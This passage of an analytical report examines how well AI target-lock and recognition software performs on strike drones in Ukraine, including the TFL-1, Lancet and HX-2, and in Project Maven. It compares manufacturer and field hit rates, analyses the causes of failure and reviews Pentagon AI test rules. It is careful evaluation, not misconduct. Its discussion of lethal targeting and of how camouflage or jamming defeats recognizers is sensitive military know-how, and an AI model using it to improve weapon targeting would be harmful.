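The National Guard commander, who goes by "Michael" and leads a drone unit called Typhoon, said that the software locked on only when the target stood out clearly from its background, and that finding targets was especially difficult in summer. A couple of tests cannot establish a hit rate, so his account is better evidence about the conditions the lock needs. He also disputed the claim that 80 percent was better than a human could do, saying that a skilled pilot with good equipment could match it. Both figures are probably the share of drones that hit after reaching the target, because jamming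 reportedly brings down at least half of FPV drones before they get there.

Only the TFL-1 results include counts of hits and launches. Ten hits in ten trial launches would happen about one time in 20 even if the true rate were 74 percent, and ten hits in 20 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 27 to 73 percent. But luck alone would rarely produce a gap this wide. If all 30 drones had had the same chance of hitting, all ten trial launches would have been among the 20 hits only about once in 160 times.

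The cause of the gap is harder to establish. The trial wasn't just an easy demonstration, since it included targets in "radio shadow", where terrain blocks the signal. Velhan doesn't report how much jamming there was in either case, what the targets were, or whether the trial took place in combat. Different units flew the two sets of missions, and one may have had better pilots. It is also unclear whether the 20 combat strikes include drones that crashed before they could lock on.

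Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a company that builds semi-autonomous drones and uses them at the front. His estimate concerns an earlier step, locking on to the target. He said that automatic targeting could "capture" fewer than half of targets because they were all camouflaged. If software locks on to half of the targets and hits 80 percent of those, it hits 40 percent overall. Matviyuk expects automatic targeting to work well against a mass offensive, when vehicles drive in the open. He sells such drones, so he had little reason to understate what they can do. Air Force Times presents Maven's 60 percent score as support for his estimate, but that score comes from a different recognizer and different images, so it has little bearing on small drones.

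### With and without the module

The clearest comparison comes from CSIS, whose interviewees put the success rate of strikes at 10 to 20 percent without automatic navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. CSIS reports that several people from different military organizations and companies agreed on these numbers. The numbers are estimates, not results of counted trials, and some of the people who gave them make or sell the navigation modules.

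How much the module helps depends heavily on the pilot. CSIS also reports that most FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled operators reach 30 to 50 percent. The official who spoke to Reuters put most FPV units at 30 to 50 percent and new pilots as low as 10 percent. If the module brings everyone to 75 percent, a new pilot who hit 10 percent of the time gets more than seven times as many hits, but a pilot who already hit half the time gets only one and a half times as many. CSIS also says the technology makes success "three to four times more likely", which fits only a starting rate near 20 percent. The module may therefore help an army short of trained pilots much more than it helps its best crews, particularly since soldiers can learn to use it in a day or less.

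CSIS adds that units need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is consistent with the hit rates but is probably not separate evidence for them. A unit needs about eight drones per hit at a 12 percent success rate and 1.3 at 75 percent.

The interviewees also defined success loosely. Ukrainian forces expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", so an explosion against a tank's thickest armor can count as a hit. A pilot who can steer to the thin armor at the back of the turret may destroy more tanks with the same number of hits.

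The comparison leaves out drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which jamming does not affect. The Institute for the Study of War reports that both armies turned to building these in large numbers in 2024 and early 2025, while machine vision lagged. For a unit that can get cable-guided drones, the useful comparison is between those drones with and without target lock.

### How a good module can give poor results

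A strike succeeds only if the drone launches, gets through to the target area, locks on and then hits. Suppose that 90 percent of drones launch, 60 percent of those get through, 80 percent of those lock on, and 80 percent of those hit:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.35

About 35 percent of missions succeed. The table follows 100 drones through the four steps.

| Stage | Drones remaining | The 35 hits as a share of these drones |
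|---|---|---|
| Taken to the launch site | 100 | 35% |
| Launched | 90 | 38% |
| Reached the target area | 54 | 64% |
| Locked on | 43 | 80% |

The module's manufacturer can truthfully claim a hit rate of 80 percent, a pilot who remembers only the drones that arrived will say about two thirds, and a commander who has to replace every drone launched will count 35 percent. All three figures are correct, and the module works as well at the front as it did on the test range.

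Such a module could still be a large improvement. Suppose that without it, jammers near the target cut the link on 70 percent of final approaches, and pilots who keep control hit 80 percent of the time. The success rate is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 13 percent, which is in the range that CSIS gives for most FPV missions. The module would nearly triple the number of hits, although two in three missions would still fail.

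In this example, better tracking would help less than getting more drones to the target. The success rate would rise from 35 to 43 percent if every locked drone hit, and to 58 percent if every launched drone got through. On long flights, losses on the way can outweigh all other causes of failure. The maker of the FP-1, a Ukrainian drone that flies deep into Russia, told Aviation Week reporter Trimble that the drone's success rate was 10 percent after Russian air defenses adapted.

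### Russia's Lancet

From the fall of 2023, videos from the screens of Russian Lancet operators often showed the words "target locked" and a box that followed the target. The feature reportedly had glitches that winter. A Lancet that struck debris instead of an armored vehicle in January 2024 may be an example, but a single video cannot show how often this happened. According to the Institute for the Study of War, combat footage showed Lancets hitting some artillery and rocket launchers but did not show them going after camouflaged targets.

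On February 14, 2024, Hambling wrote that Lancet videos from the previous two weeks or so no longer showed the box or the label. He concluded that Russia had introduced the software too early and withdrawn it. Three specialists consulted for Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t* (2024) thought this probable: Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, Samuel Bendett of CNA, and Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory. Kott, however, doubted that independent confirmation could exist.

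The markings may also have disappeared because Russian units edited them out or changed which videos they published. Viewers cannot tell whether the software was steering the drone or only highlighting the target for its operator. Hambling's explanation is still the most likely, because the markings disappeared soon after the reported glitches.

Russia did not abandon target lock. By March 2025 Hambling was writing that the problems "now seem to have been solved" and that operators used the lock in about a third of attacks. Lancets carry more powerful processors than the roughly $100 computers in many Ukrainian drones, which may have helped. But the one-third figure measures how often operators used the lock, not how often those attacks hit. Operators might save the lock for targets protected by jamming, where they need it most, or for conspicuous targets, where it works best.

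A Russian claim about another drone is no easier to check. According to Shephard Media's *Russia claims to have developed AI-based aiming system for kamikaze drone*, the designer of the Gadfly FPV drone said its software analyzed, identified and helped attack targets with 90 percent accuracy. He did not say which of those tasks the figure measured. Pettyjohn told Breaking Defense that Russian industry often makes "pretty outlandish claims" and that its weapons perform much worse in practice.

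### The German HX-2

The HX-2 is a 12-kilogram strike drone with a claimed range of up to 100 kilometers. Its maker, the Munich company Helsing, said in July 2025 that the drone would qualify for use in Ukraine within weeks, according to Fiorenza's *Ukraine conflict*. By some accounts, tests at the front went badly.

In January 2026 Bloomberg reported on a presentation that a unit of the German defense ministry had prepared the previous November. According to the Kyiv Post's summary of the report, only 25 percent of the HX-2s launched when Ukraine's 14th Regiment tested them. Three people told Bloomberg that the cause was mechanical trouble with the catapult, according to Militarnyi's *WELT* (2026), which also summarizes an investigation by the German newspaper of that name. A drone that fails to leave its catapult or crashes just after takeoff should count as a failed mission but not as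 a recognition failure.

The tested drones may not have had target lock. Helsing had planned three AI functions: steering in the final approach, navigation on the way, and help with finding targets by camera. The Kyiv Post reports that the drones lacked the components for any of them, while UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* reports that they had only some of the functions. If the final-approach function was missing, the tests show that Ukraine received an unfinished product but provide no evidence about how well Helsing's lock works.

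WELT's investigation cites a Ukrainian document in which HX-2s hit their targets in five of 14 cases, or 36 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 13 to 65 percent. According to Militarnyi, the main causes were unstable video, a limited ability to acquire targets, and touchscreen controls that forced operators into risky maneuvers. The first two would directly hamper a lock, since a pilot has to see a target to mark it.

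The 25 percent launch rate and the five hits in 14 cannot both describe the same set of attempted launches, because if only a quarter of 14 drones had launched, no more than three or four could have hit anything. The 14 cases either include only drones that took off or come from other tests.

WELT also interviewed a soldier called Jura, whose unit flew the drone. According to the passage quoted by IMI, a German group that opposes buying such drones, about 40 percent of the unit's missions ended in hits or near misses. Almost one drone in five crashed at launch or was lost in flight to jamming or technical defects. About 15 percent were shot down or failed because the target tracking malfunctioned, so the reported tracking faults affected at most that share. The remaining quarter of missions is unexplained. Helsing employees later went to the front with the unit, and more drones crashed right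 after launch.

Helsing rejected much of this. In a statement about Bloomberg's findings, the company said it did not know of the presentation and denied that many HX-2s had failed at takeoff, according to the Kyiv Post. A spokeswoman for the German ministry said its leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's report, says Helsing also called the officially documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging", without giving the rate. The company added that it was too early to judge the drone's performance at the front.

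*Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders* (Chomsky, 2026) reports that Helsing also said more than six Ukrainian units had asked for the HX-2, and that the unit that tested it at the front wanted over 1,000 more. The company claimed hit rates "very close to or of 100%" in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya, but the report gives no number of flights for these tests. The requests are evidence that some soldiers valued the drone, but the German armed forces pay for it, so a Ukrainian unit gives up little by asking.

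Results improved in 2026. During Project Flytrap, a US Army exercise in Lithuania, 17 HX-2s made 15 successful engagements and had two near misses, according to Litnarovych's *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania*, which cites an Axios article. The Army's chief technology officer said Helsing's engineers were there "in force". razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania* says the exercise included active jamming. That article may be unreliable, because it gives a figure for unused HX-2 stock that the Kyiv Post gives for Helsing's older drone, the HF-1.

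The difference between hitting 5 times in 14 and 15 times in 17 is too large to be luck. It could reflect repairs to the drone, added software, trained crews with engineers beside them, or the lack of Russian attempts to shoot it down. The published accounts do not show how much each contributed.

A later combat report, DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*, is more useful because it counts failed launches. Soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade said that about 80 percent of the HX-2s they launched hit their targets, and they blamed the failures on faulty catapult launches or extreme signal loss. To reach 80 percent in a four-step chain like the one above, each step would have to succeed about 95 percent of the time on average. The soldiers' explanation also implies that no drone missed after locking on, which would be remarkable. The report is based on a video by UNITED24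 Media, a state-owned Ukrainian outlet, and does not state the number of launches.

The HX-2 was evidently in regular use by then, since UNITED24 Media reported Russian complaints that HX-2s were hunting targets deep behind the front. The drone very probably worked better in the summer of 2026 than it had in 2025, but no published count shows how much better or how much of the gain came from its target lock.

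### Strikes that pilots credit to the lock

Pilots say some strikes would have been impossible without the software. In one of these, a pilot with the call sign Mex hit an apparent Russian tank 20 kilometers away. He could set an approximate point several kilometers away and let the system home in once the target was in view, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, a summary of the Reuters interview. Such accounts are good evidence that the lock makes new kinds of attack possible, but they don't show how many similar attempts failed. Developers told Reuters that results vary with weather, visibility and interference.

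The 2026 campaign against Russian supply trucks suggests that the technology can work on a large scale. An officer of the First Corps Azov says in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (2026) that his unit started testing modified fixed-wing drones in early winter and was using them in combat by January or February. One type is the Hornet, made by Schmidt's drone venture, also called Swift Beat. The drones normally reach about 50 kilometers, or up to 250 with modified propulsion and Starlink satellite links.

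Units divide the roads into sections and send drones to hunt along them. The software can recognize a type of vehicle and steer the final approach. It could also attack without a person, but the officer said that, by policy, the operator decides whether to attack.

*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 on FPV drones and to 2026 on longer-range drones. Axe contrasts this with the experience of a Slovak volunteer who served on an FPV team for six months in 2024 and 2025 and came away disillusioned, partly because of jamming (Jajcay, 2025, *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*). Axe thinks AI may make the longer-range drones decisive.

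Neither the officer nor Axe gives a hit rate. The fuel shortages the officer pointed to in Crimea and other occupied areas are evidence that the campaign destroyed or deterred many trucks. But enough drones can cause shortages even with a low hit rate, and Ukraine builds tens of thousands of this type a year.

Target lock is only one of the changes behind the drones' success. The officer said Russia cannot protect every road in an area 300 kilometers deep, so the drones meet fewer defenses than they would near the front. Army Recognition reports that Starlink and relay links keep the drones connected on the way, and that onboard software plays a growing role at the end of the flight. The officer estimated that jamming makes up only about 10 percent of Russia's efforts against drones, with the rest including nets, interceptor drones and men with shotguns. On these roads, the software may help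 more by letting a crew launch several drones at once than by overcoming jamming.

Trucks on a road are also easy targets for a camera. Michael had said that the lock would be especially useful against unarmored vehicles and small groups of infantry on roads. The campaign's success therefore doesn't contradict Matviyuk's complaint about camouflaged targets at the front.

Russian crews have begun painting white stripes and swirls on their trucks, apparently to confuse the drones' software. If the paint works, it is probably because it makes the trucks look unlike the training images. It might not help against a plain pixel tracker, and a bold pattern could even make the truck easier to track.

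### Unconfirmed strikes and published videos

A drone that loses its link after locking on sends back no picture of the impact. Dmytro Vovchuk of NORDA Dynamics told Reuters in 2024 that his company could not always confirm strikes visually because the most valuable targets have the heaviest jamming around them. He was sure of three destroyed tanks and many strikes on supply targets. His company had delivered over 10,000 copies of its software by then, but a hit rate can't be calculated because nobody has published how many of the drones using it flew or what they attacked.

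A hit rate can change a lot depending on how unseen strikes are counted. Suppose 100 drones lock on. Forty keep their link, and the pilots see 32 of them hit. The other 60 lose it, and 30 of those hit without anyone seeing. The hit rate is 80% if the unseen strikes are left out, 32% if they are all counted as misses, and 62% if every actual hit is counted.

| How the unit treats the 60 unseen strikes | Hit rate |
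|---|---|
| Counts them as misses | 32% |
| Leaves them out | 80% |
| Counts them as hits | 92% |
| Knows what really happened | 62% |

Leaving out the unseen strikes removes the flights for which the lock was designed, those in which the pilot lost the link. A pilot who still had a link could often have finished the attack by hand. Units can count hits more accurately by sending another drone to watch. The Azov officer mentioned a video in which one fixed-wing drone observed the target while another hit it.

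Published videos are a poor substitute for such counts. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's new middle strike drone campaign aims to strangle Russian logistics* describes a large number of strike videos on social media, including one that cuts out just before impact. A unit that hits ten trucks with 100 drones can publish ten successful attacks and no failures. An earlier drone may also have already disabled the vehicle shown in a video.

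Secrecy and leaks can make the drones' public record look worse than their actual performance. The Azov officer would not name some of the drones used in the campaign because Russia had not yet captured any of them, so their successes may never become public. The reports of HX-2 crashes came out while Germany was deciding on orders from Helsing and a competitor, each initially worth 269 million euros. People who leak defects at such a time have little reason to mention successful flights.

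## What retraining and repairs reveal about the causes

A low hit rate in the field can come from unfamiliar images, a poor camera, a broken radio link, a well-hidden target or an overworked analyst. Engineers can tell these causes apart by running the same recording through the software repeatedly, changing one thing each time. Armies seldom publish such experiments, but the repairs to Project Maven and to strike drones in Ukraine provide some of the same evidence.

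### How to test a cause

Suppose a recognizer found 90 percent of the vehicles in its test, and a unit reports that it finds 40 percent in the field. Engineers can replay the recorded field images through the version of the software that passed the test, at the same threshold. If it again finds about 90 percent, the loss comes from something outside the recognizer, such as a slow computer, a confusing display or analysts who ignore the boxes it draws. If it finds about 40 percent, the loss comes from something about the images.

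Engineers can retrain the software on some of the field images and test it on field images from other days and places. They also need a control, a version trained for just as long on extra images from the old collection. If both versions improve equally, the improvement came from the extra training rather than the field images.

Analysts should search the same images, so that the engineers know how much a person can see in them. The correct answers have to come from another source, such as a later search on the ground. The table gives four invented sets of results.

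| Old version on field images | Retrained version | Analysts | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | Not needed | Not needed | Computers, display or users |
| 40% | 85% | 90% | The training images lacked the field conditions |
| 40% | 45% | 90% | Too few field images, bad labels or a model too small to learn from them |
| 40% | 45% | 50% | The camera cannot show the vehicles, or the enemy has hidden them |

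Successful retraining does not rule out enemy adaptation as the cause of a failure, because a new camouflage pattern is also missing from the training images until somebody photographs it. Testers could have included the pattern only if the enemy was already using it when they ran the tests, so the date of the change matters.

Engineers can also change one condition at a time, as Novak and colleagues did when they compared tanks with and without fuel drums. This can miss harm that arises only when conditions combine. A recognizer might find 90 percent of vehicles from the side in summer, 80 percent from the side in snow, 80 percent from overhead in summer, and 30 percent from overhead in snow. Engineers who had tested snow and the overhead view separately would have expected about 70 percent for the two together. Testing combinations would reveal the problem, but ten conditions that can each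 be present or absent make 1,024 combinations, so testers have to choose the ones that matter.

Statistics can help when nobody can control the conditions. In *Evaluation Testbed for ATD Performance Prediction (ETAPP)*, Ralph, Eaton and colleagues (2007) ran two target detectors on 80 thermal images from an Air Force collection. They measured properties of each image, such as clutter, and used them to fit a formula that predicted each detector's results. They then added to the formula how far each image's clutter and other measures were from the average of the training images.

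For the detector that had learned from examples, adding the distances let the formula explain 80 percent of the variation between images in detection, up from 54 percent, and 72 percent in false alarms, up from 29 percent. For the detector that used rules written by a person, the formula explained only 23 percent of the variation in detection and 50 percent in false alarms, even with the distances. The two detectors had similar average scores but failed on different images.

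The result supports the idea that unfamiliar images cause much of the trouble for software that learns from examples. But some of the gain is probably luck, because the second formula had about twice as many measures to choose from, and the paper reports how well the formula fits these 80 images, not how well it predicts new ones.

### Maven's recovery in Ukraine

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the detection scores of Maven's recognizers fell to between 10 and 30 percent, Manson told The Wire China. After the overnight retraining on new satellite images, the scores "started to come back up", though it took time. She gave no later score in the interview, so the public record doesn't show how far they recovered.

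The recovery is still evidence that the training images lacked something, and it fits the fact that models trained mainly on desert images failed on snow and tanks. But the snow melted in the same weeks, and a recognizer that finds 60 percent of tanks on bare ground and 30 percent in snow would have doubled its score by April without any retraining. The team also tested on new images, which may have been easier, since a column on a road is easier to find than a tank under trees. Running the February version on the April images would have separated the effect of the retraining from the effects of the other changes.

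The amount of retraining is also uncertain. According to *Point, click, destroy*, training a single model might take 10,000 accurately labeled images. At two minutes per image, labeling them would take 333 hours, or one night for about 40 people. The companies may have had such a team, but they more likely adjusted existing models with fewer new images.

Luck may also have raised the scores of the roughly two dozen models that the project chose from more than 1,500 in 2021 and 2022. If all 1,500 could really identify half of the tanks, and the project scored each on 100 images, the best two dozen would average about 63 percent by luck alone. With 10,000 images, the best two dozen would average about 51 percent. The project could have checked for this by scoring the chosen models again on images it had not used to choose them.

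Destroyed tanks are the clearest case of missing data. A model that has seen few wrecks has little chance of telling them from working tanks. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over most of Maven in 2023, told C4ISRNET that May that the agency had not typically trained its models to recognize destroyed equipment but had begun to because of the war in Ukraine (*Geospatial-intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI*). The official gave no scores, so it is unknown how well the new training worked.

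Maven was still making ten false detections per square kilometer long after it was retrained. More pictures of tanks would do little to reduce these errors. The software needs pictures of the barns, trucks and shadows it mistakes for tanks, labeled as something else.

Several practices made it harder for the team to find the causes. At first it had no measure of human accuracy to compare with the software's, Manson told The Wire China, so when the software missed a tank, the team could not tell whether the model was bad or nobody could have found the tank in that image. The labels were also unreliable. The first labelers were volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. The project then hired companies, with varying success. If the labels omit 20 of 100 tanks, a recognizer that finds all 100 will be scored as making 20 false reports.

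Soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps also switched algorithms off when they noticed that accuracy had dropped, according to Probasco. This was sensible, but a log of the software's reports would therefore omit the periods when it performed worst. Engineers would need the original images to find out what the software would have reported.

The corps's practice of giving several companies the same task was more helpful. Probasco describes 90-day cycles in which rival companies tried different approaches and a separate firm, MORSE Corporation, ran continuous tests. If every company's model fails on the same snowy images, the images or the shared training data are the likely cause. If one model succeeds, the images evidently contain enough information to identify the targets, and the fault lies in how the other companies built or trained their models. Nobody has published a comparison of the companies'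 models on the same images.

### Ship recognizers for the Pacific

The attempt to put Maven's recognizers on drones for a possible war with China shows what can go wrong when data are plentiful. In 2023 the project began a large effort to photograph Chinese ships, collecting hundreds of thousands of images and other recordings from ships, buoys, ports and infrared cameras. The Navy had been wiping the hard drives on its P-8 submarine-hunting planes after each mission, which made it impossible to replay old missions, and the project had to overcome some resistance to get the planes' data. One use for the ship recognizers was Replicator, a Pentagon program to build large numbers of cheap drones.

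By the summer of 2025 the team could show Gen. Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a recognizer that identified a Chinese destroyer. A demonstration with a chosen ship is weak evidence of the error rate. Manson told Bateman in an interview that the recognizers succeeded only sometimes and that the drone effort "fell flat to some extent".

Manson mainly blames the work of fitting the software to the drones. Each of the many kinds of drone needed its own integration, the algorithms were never delivered on time, and Pentagon offices fought each other. Drone companies said their own recognizers were good enough. Manson told Hendrix that, as she understands it, the companies had trained theirs on much less data.

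The companies may have been right even though they had less data, because a recognizer trained on a modest number of images from a drone's own camera can beat one trained on far more images from other cameras. For example, a camera 30 meters up in a port can see a ship's waterline from almost 20 kilometers away, while one 2 meters above the sea can see it only within 5 kilometers. The Pentagon could have settled the dispute by running both recognizers on the same recordings from the same drone, but no such result is public.

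The systems had problems besides integration. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be" despite the enormous collection, and that a single drop of spray on the lens could interrupt tracking on a boat with one camera. Training on more pictures of destroyers would not fix a blocked view. Engineers would have to add a second lens or design the tracker to find the ship again once the view clears.

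The effort did not fail completely. Manson writes in her book that drone boats now carry Maven algorithms, but she does not say how accurate they are. People also told her that the military would accept more errors at sea, where a weapon that misses hits water. Accepting more errors would lower the accuracy requirement without improving the recognizers.

### Software updates and enemy changes

Updates to the modules on Ukrainian drones could show whether poor results come from missing data or from an enemy that adapts. If the original training images were the problem, adding better ones should produce a lasting improvement. If the enemy adapts, performance should rise after each update and fall again when it changes its camouflage, jamming or tactics.

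A company could separate the two by keeping old software and old footage. Suppose it has one software version and one set of videos from January, and one of each from June, after Russian crews have repainted their trucks. The table gives invented shares of trucks that the software recognizes.

| Software | January videos | June videos |
|---|---|---|
| January version | 80% | 50% |
| June version | 82% | 78% |

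The old software scores 80 percent on the January videos and 50 percent on the June videos. That 30-point drop measures the combined effect of the paint and anything else that changed. The update regains 28 of those points, bringing the score to 78 percent. A company that compared only the 80 percent with the 78 would miss both the drop and the recovery. If the updated software had scored 52 percent on the June videos, the update would have failed, and the company would need to find out whether people could still recognize the trucks.

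Published sources date several changes but don't show how much any of them affected recognition. Russia's Lancet drones apparently lost their target lock in early 2024 and had it back by March 2025, which suggests that the makers repaired a fault, but no hit rates exist from before and after. The German HX-2 did much better in 2026 than in 2025, but its launches, crews and software may all have improved. The white stripes that appeared on Russian trucks in 2026 are the best example of a change aimed at recognition itself, but nobody has published recognition scores from before and after the trucks were painted.

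Jamming is a different kind of adaptation because it cuts the link without changing how the target looks, so replaying video would not reveal its effect. The turn to fiber-optic drones in 2024 and early 2025 suggests that both armies were losing more strikes to broken links than to poor recognition. But a drone that could lock on early and finish the attack alone would also have solved part of the jamming problem, so the turn to cable is evidence that target lock was not yet reliable enough.

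*'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that Enabled Intelligence, an American company, is to train recognizers for drone swarms on 500,000 hours of video from the war. Most of the video is useless for training until people label it. Labeling one frame from each minute of video would produce 30 million images and, at a minute per image, take 500,000 hours, or about a year's work for 250 people.

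Such footage should help with snow, mud, wrecks and partly hidden vehicles, which earlier collections lacked. It may help less with the last seconds of a jammed attack, because the drone usually destroys its own recordings when it hits. It will also become outdated, since a recognizer trained on trucks from 2024 may have had no examples of the paint used in 2026.

### American test rules in 2026

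The Department of Defense's manual on operational tests of AI, in effect since December 2024, gives testers most of what they need to find out why a recognizer performs worse in the field. It covers recognizers that learn from labeled images but excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods for them mature. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, still listed the manual on its web page *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* in March 2026.

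Under the manual, developers train a model on one set of data, adjust its settings on another, and share a third, the test set, with the testers. The testers also keep an independent set to themselves, which should grow over time. If a recognizer finds 90 percent of vehicles in the shared set but 60 percent in the independent one, the training images probably did not cover the conditions in the independent set.

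Testers must also evaluate the model after engineers have installed it in the complete system, with its computers and users. If the same recognizer drops from 60 to 40 percent once it is on a drone, the cause is the camera, the processor or the installation. This kind of test would have exposed the trouble with the Pacific drones. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical scores for a single module may not reflect how well a system performs in operations.

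Frequent retraining makes these rules harder to apply. According to the manual, training twice on the same images can produce different models, so a test result strictly describes one version. If companies retrain overnight, as they did for Ukraine, there is no time for a field test before each release, though testers could test each new version on the independent images every morning. Testers also need the developers' cooperation to measure how far an image is from the training data or to retrain a model themselves. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many test methods from AI research do not suit Pentagon programs because one organization builds the systems and another tests them.

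The office that oversees these tests has shrunk since the manual appeared. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 82 civilians and 12 military personnel to 30 and 15, according to DefenseScoop. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reports that the order also removed most of the office's contract staff, between 100 and 200 people. Hegseth said the office did redundant work that slowed weapons delivery, and he expected the cuts to save about $300 million a year. Senator Warren's office (2026) cites a USNI News report that put the budget cut at 80 percent.

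GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests of 173 weapon systems. The cuts fell partly on the officers who assess individual programs. The office also shortened its oversight list in 2025, for several reasons. The services' own test agencies still run the tests, so a smaller office does not necessarily mean worse tests. GAO did not compare test results from before and after the cuts.

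The shorter list matters for AI because, under the manual, only programs on that list need the office's approval to depart from its procedures. GAO also asked Congress to consider whether the office should be explicitly required to oversee programs in the Pentagon's fast-track process, which Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) describes as growing, and whether the Pentagon should build its own store of digital test data, which a contractor now manages. Engineers would need such a store to replay an old test when a recognizer fails in the field.
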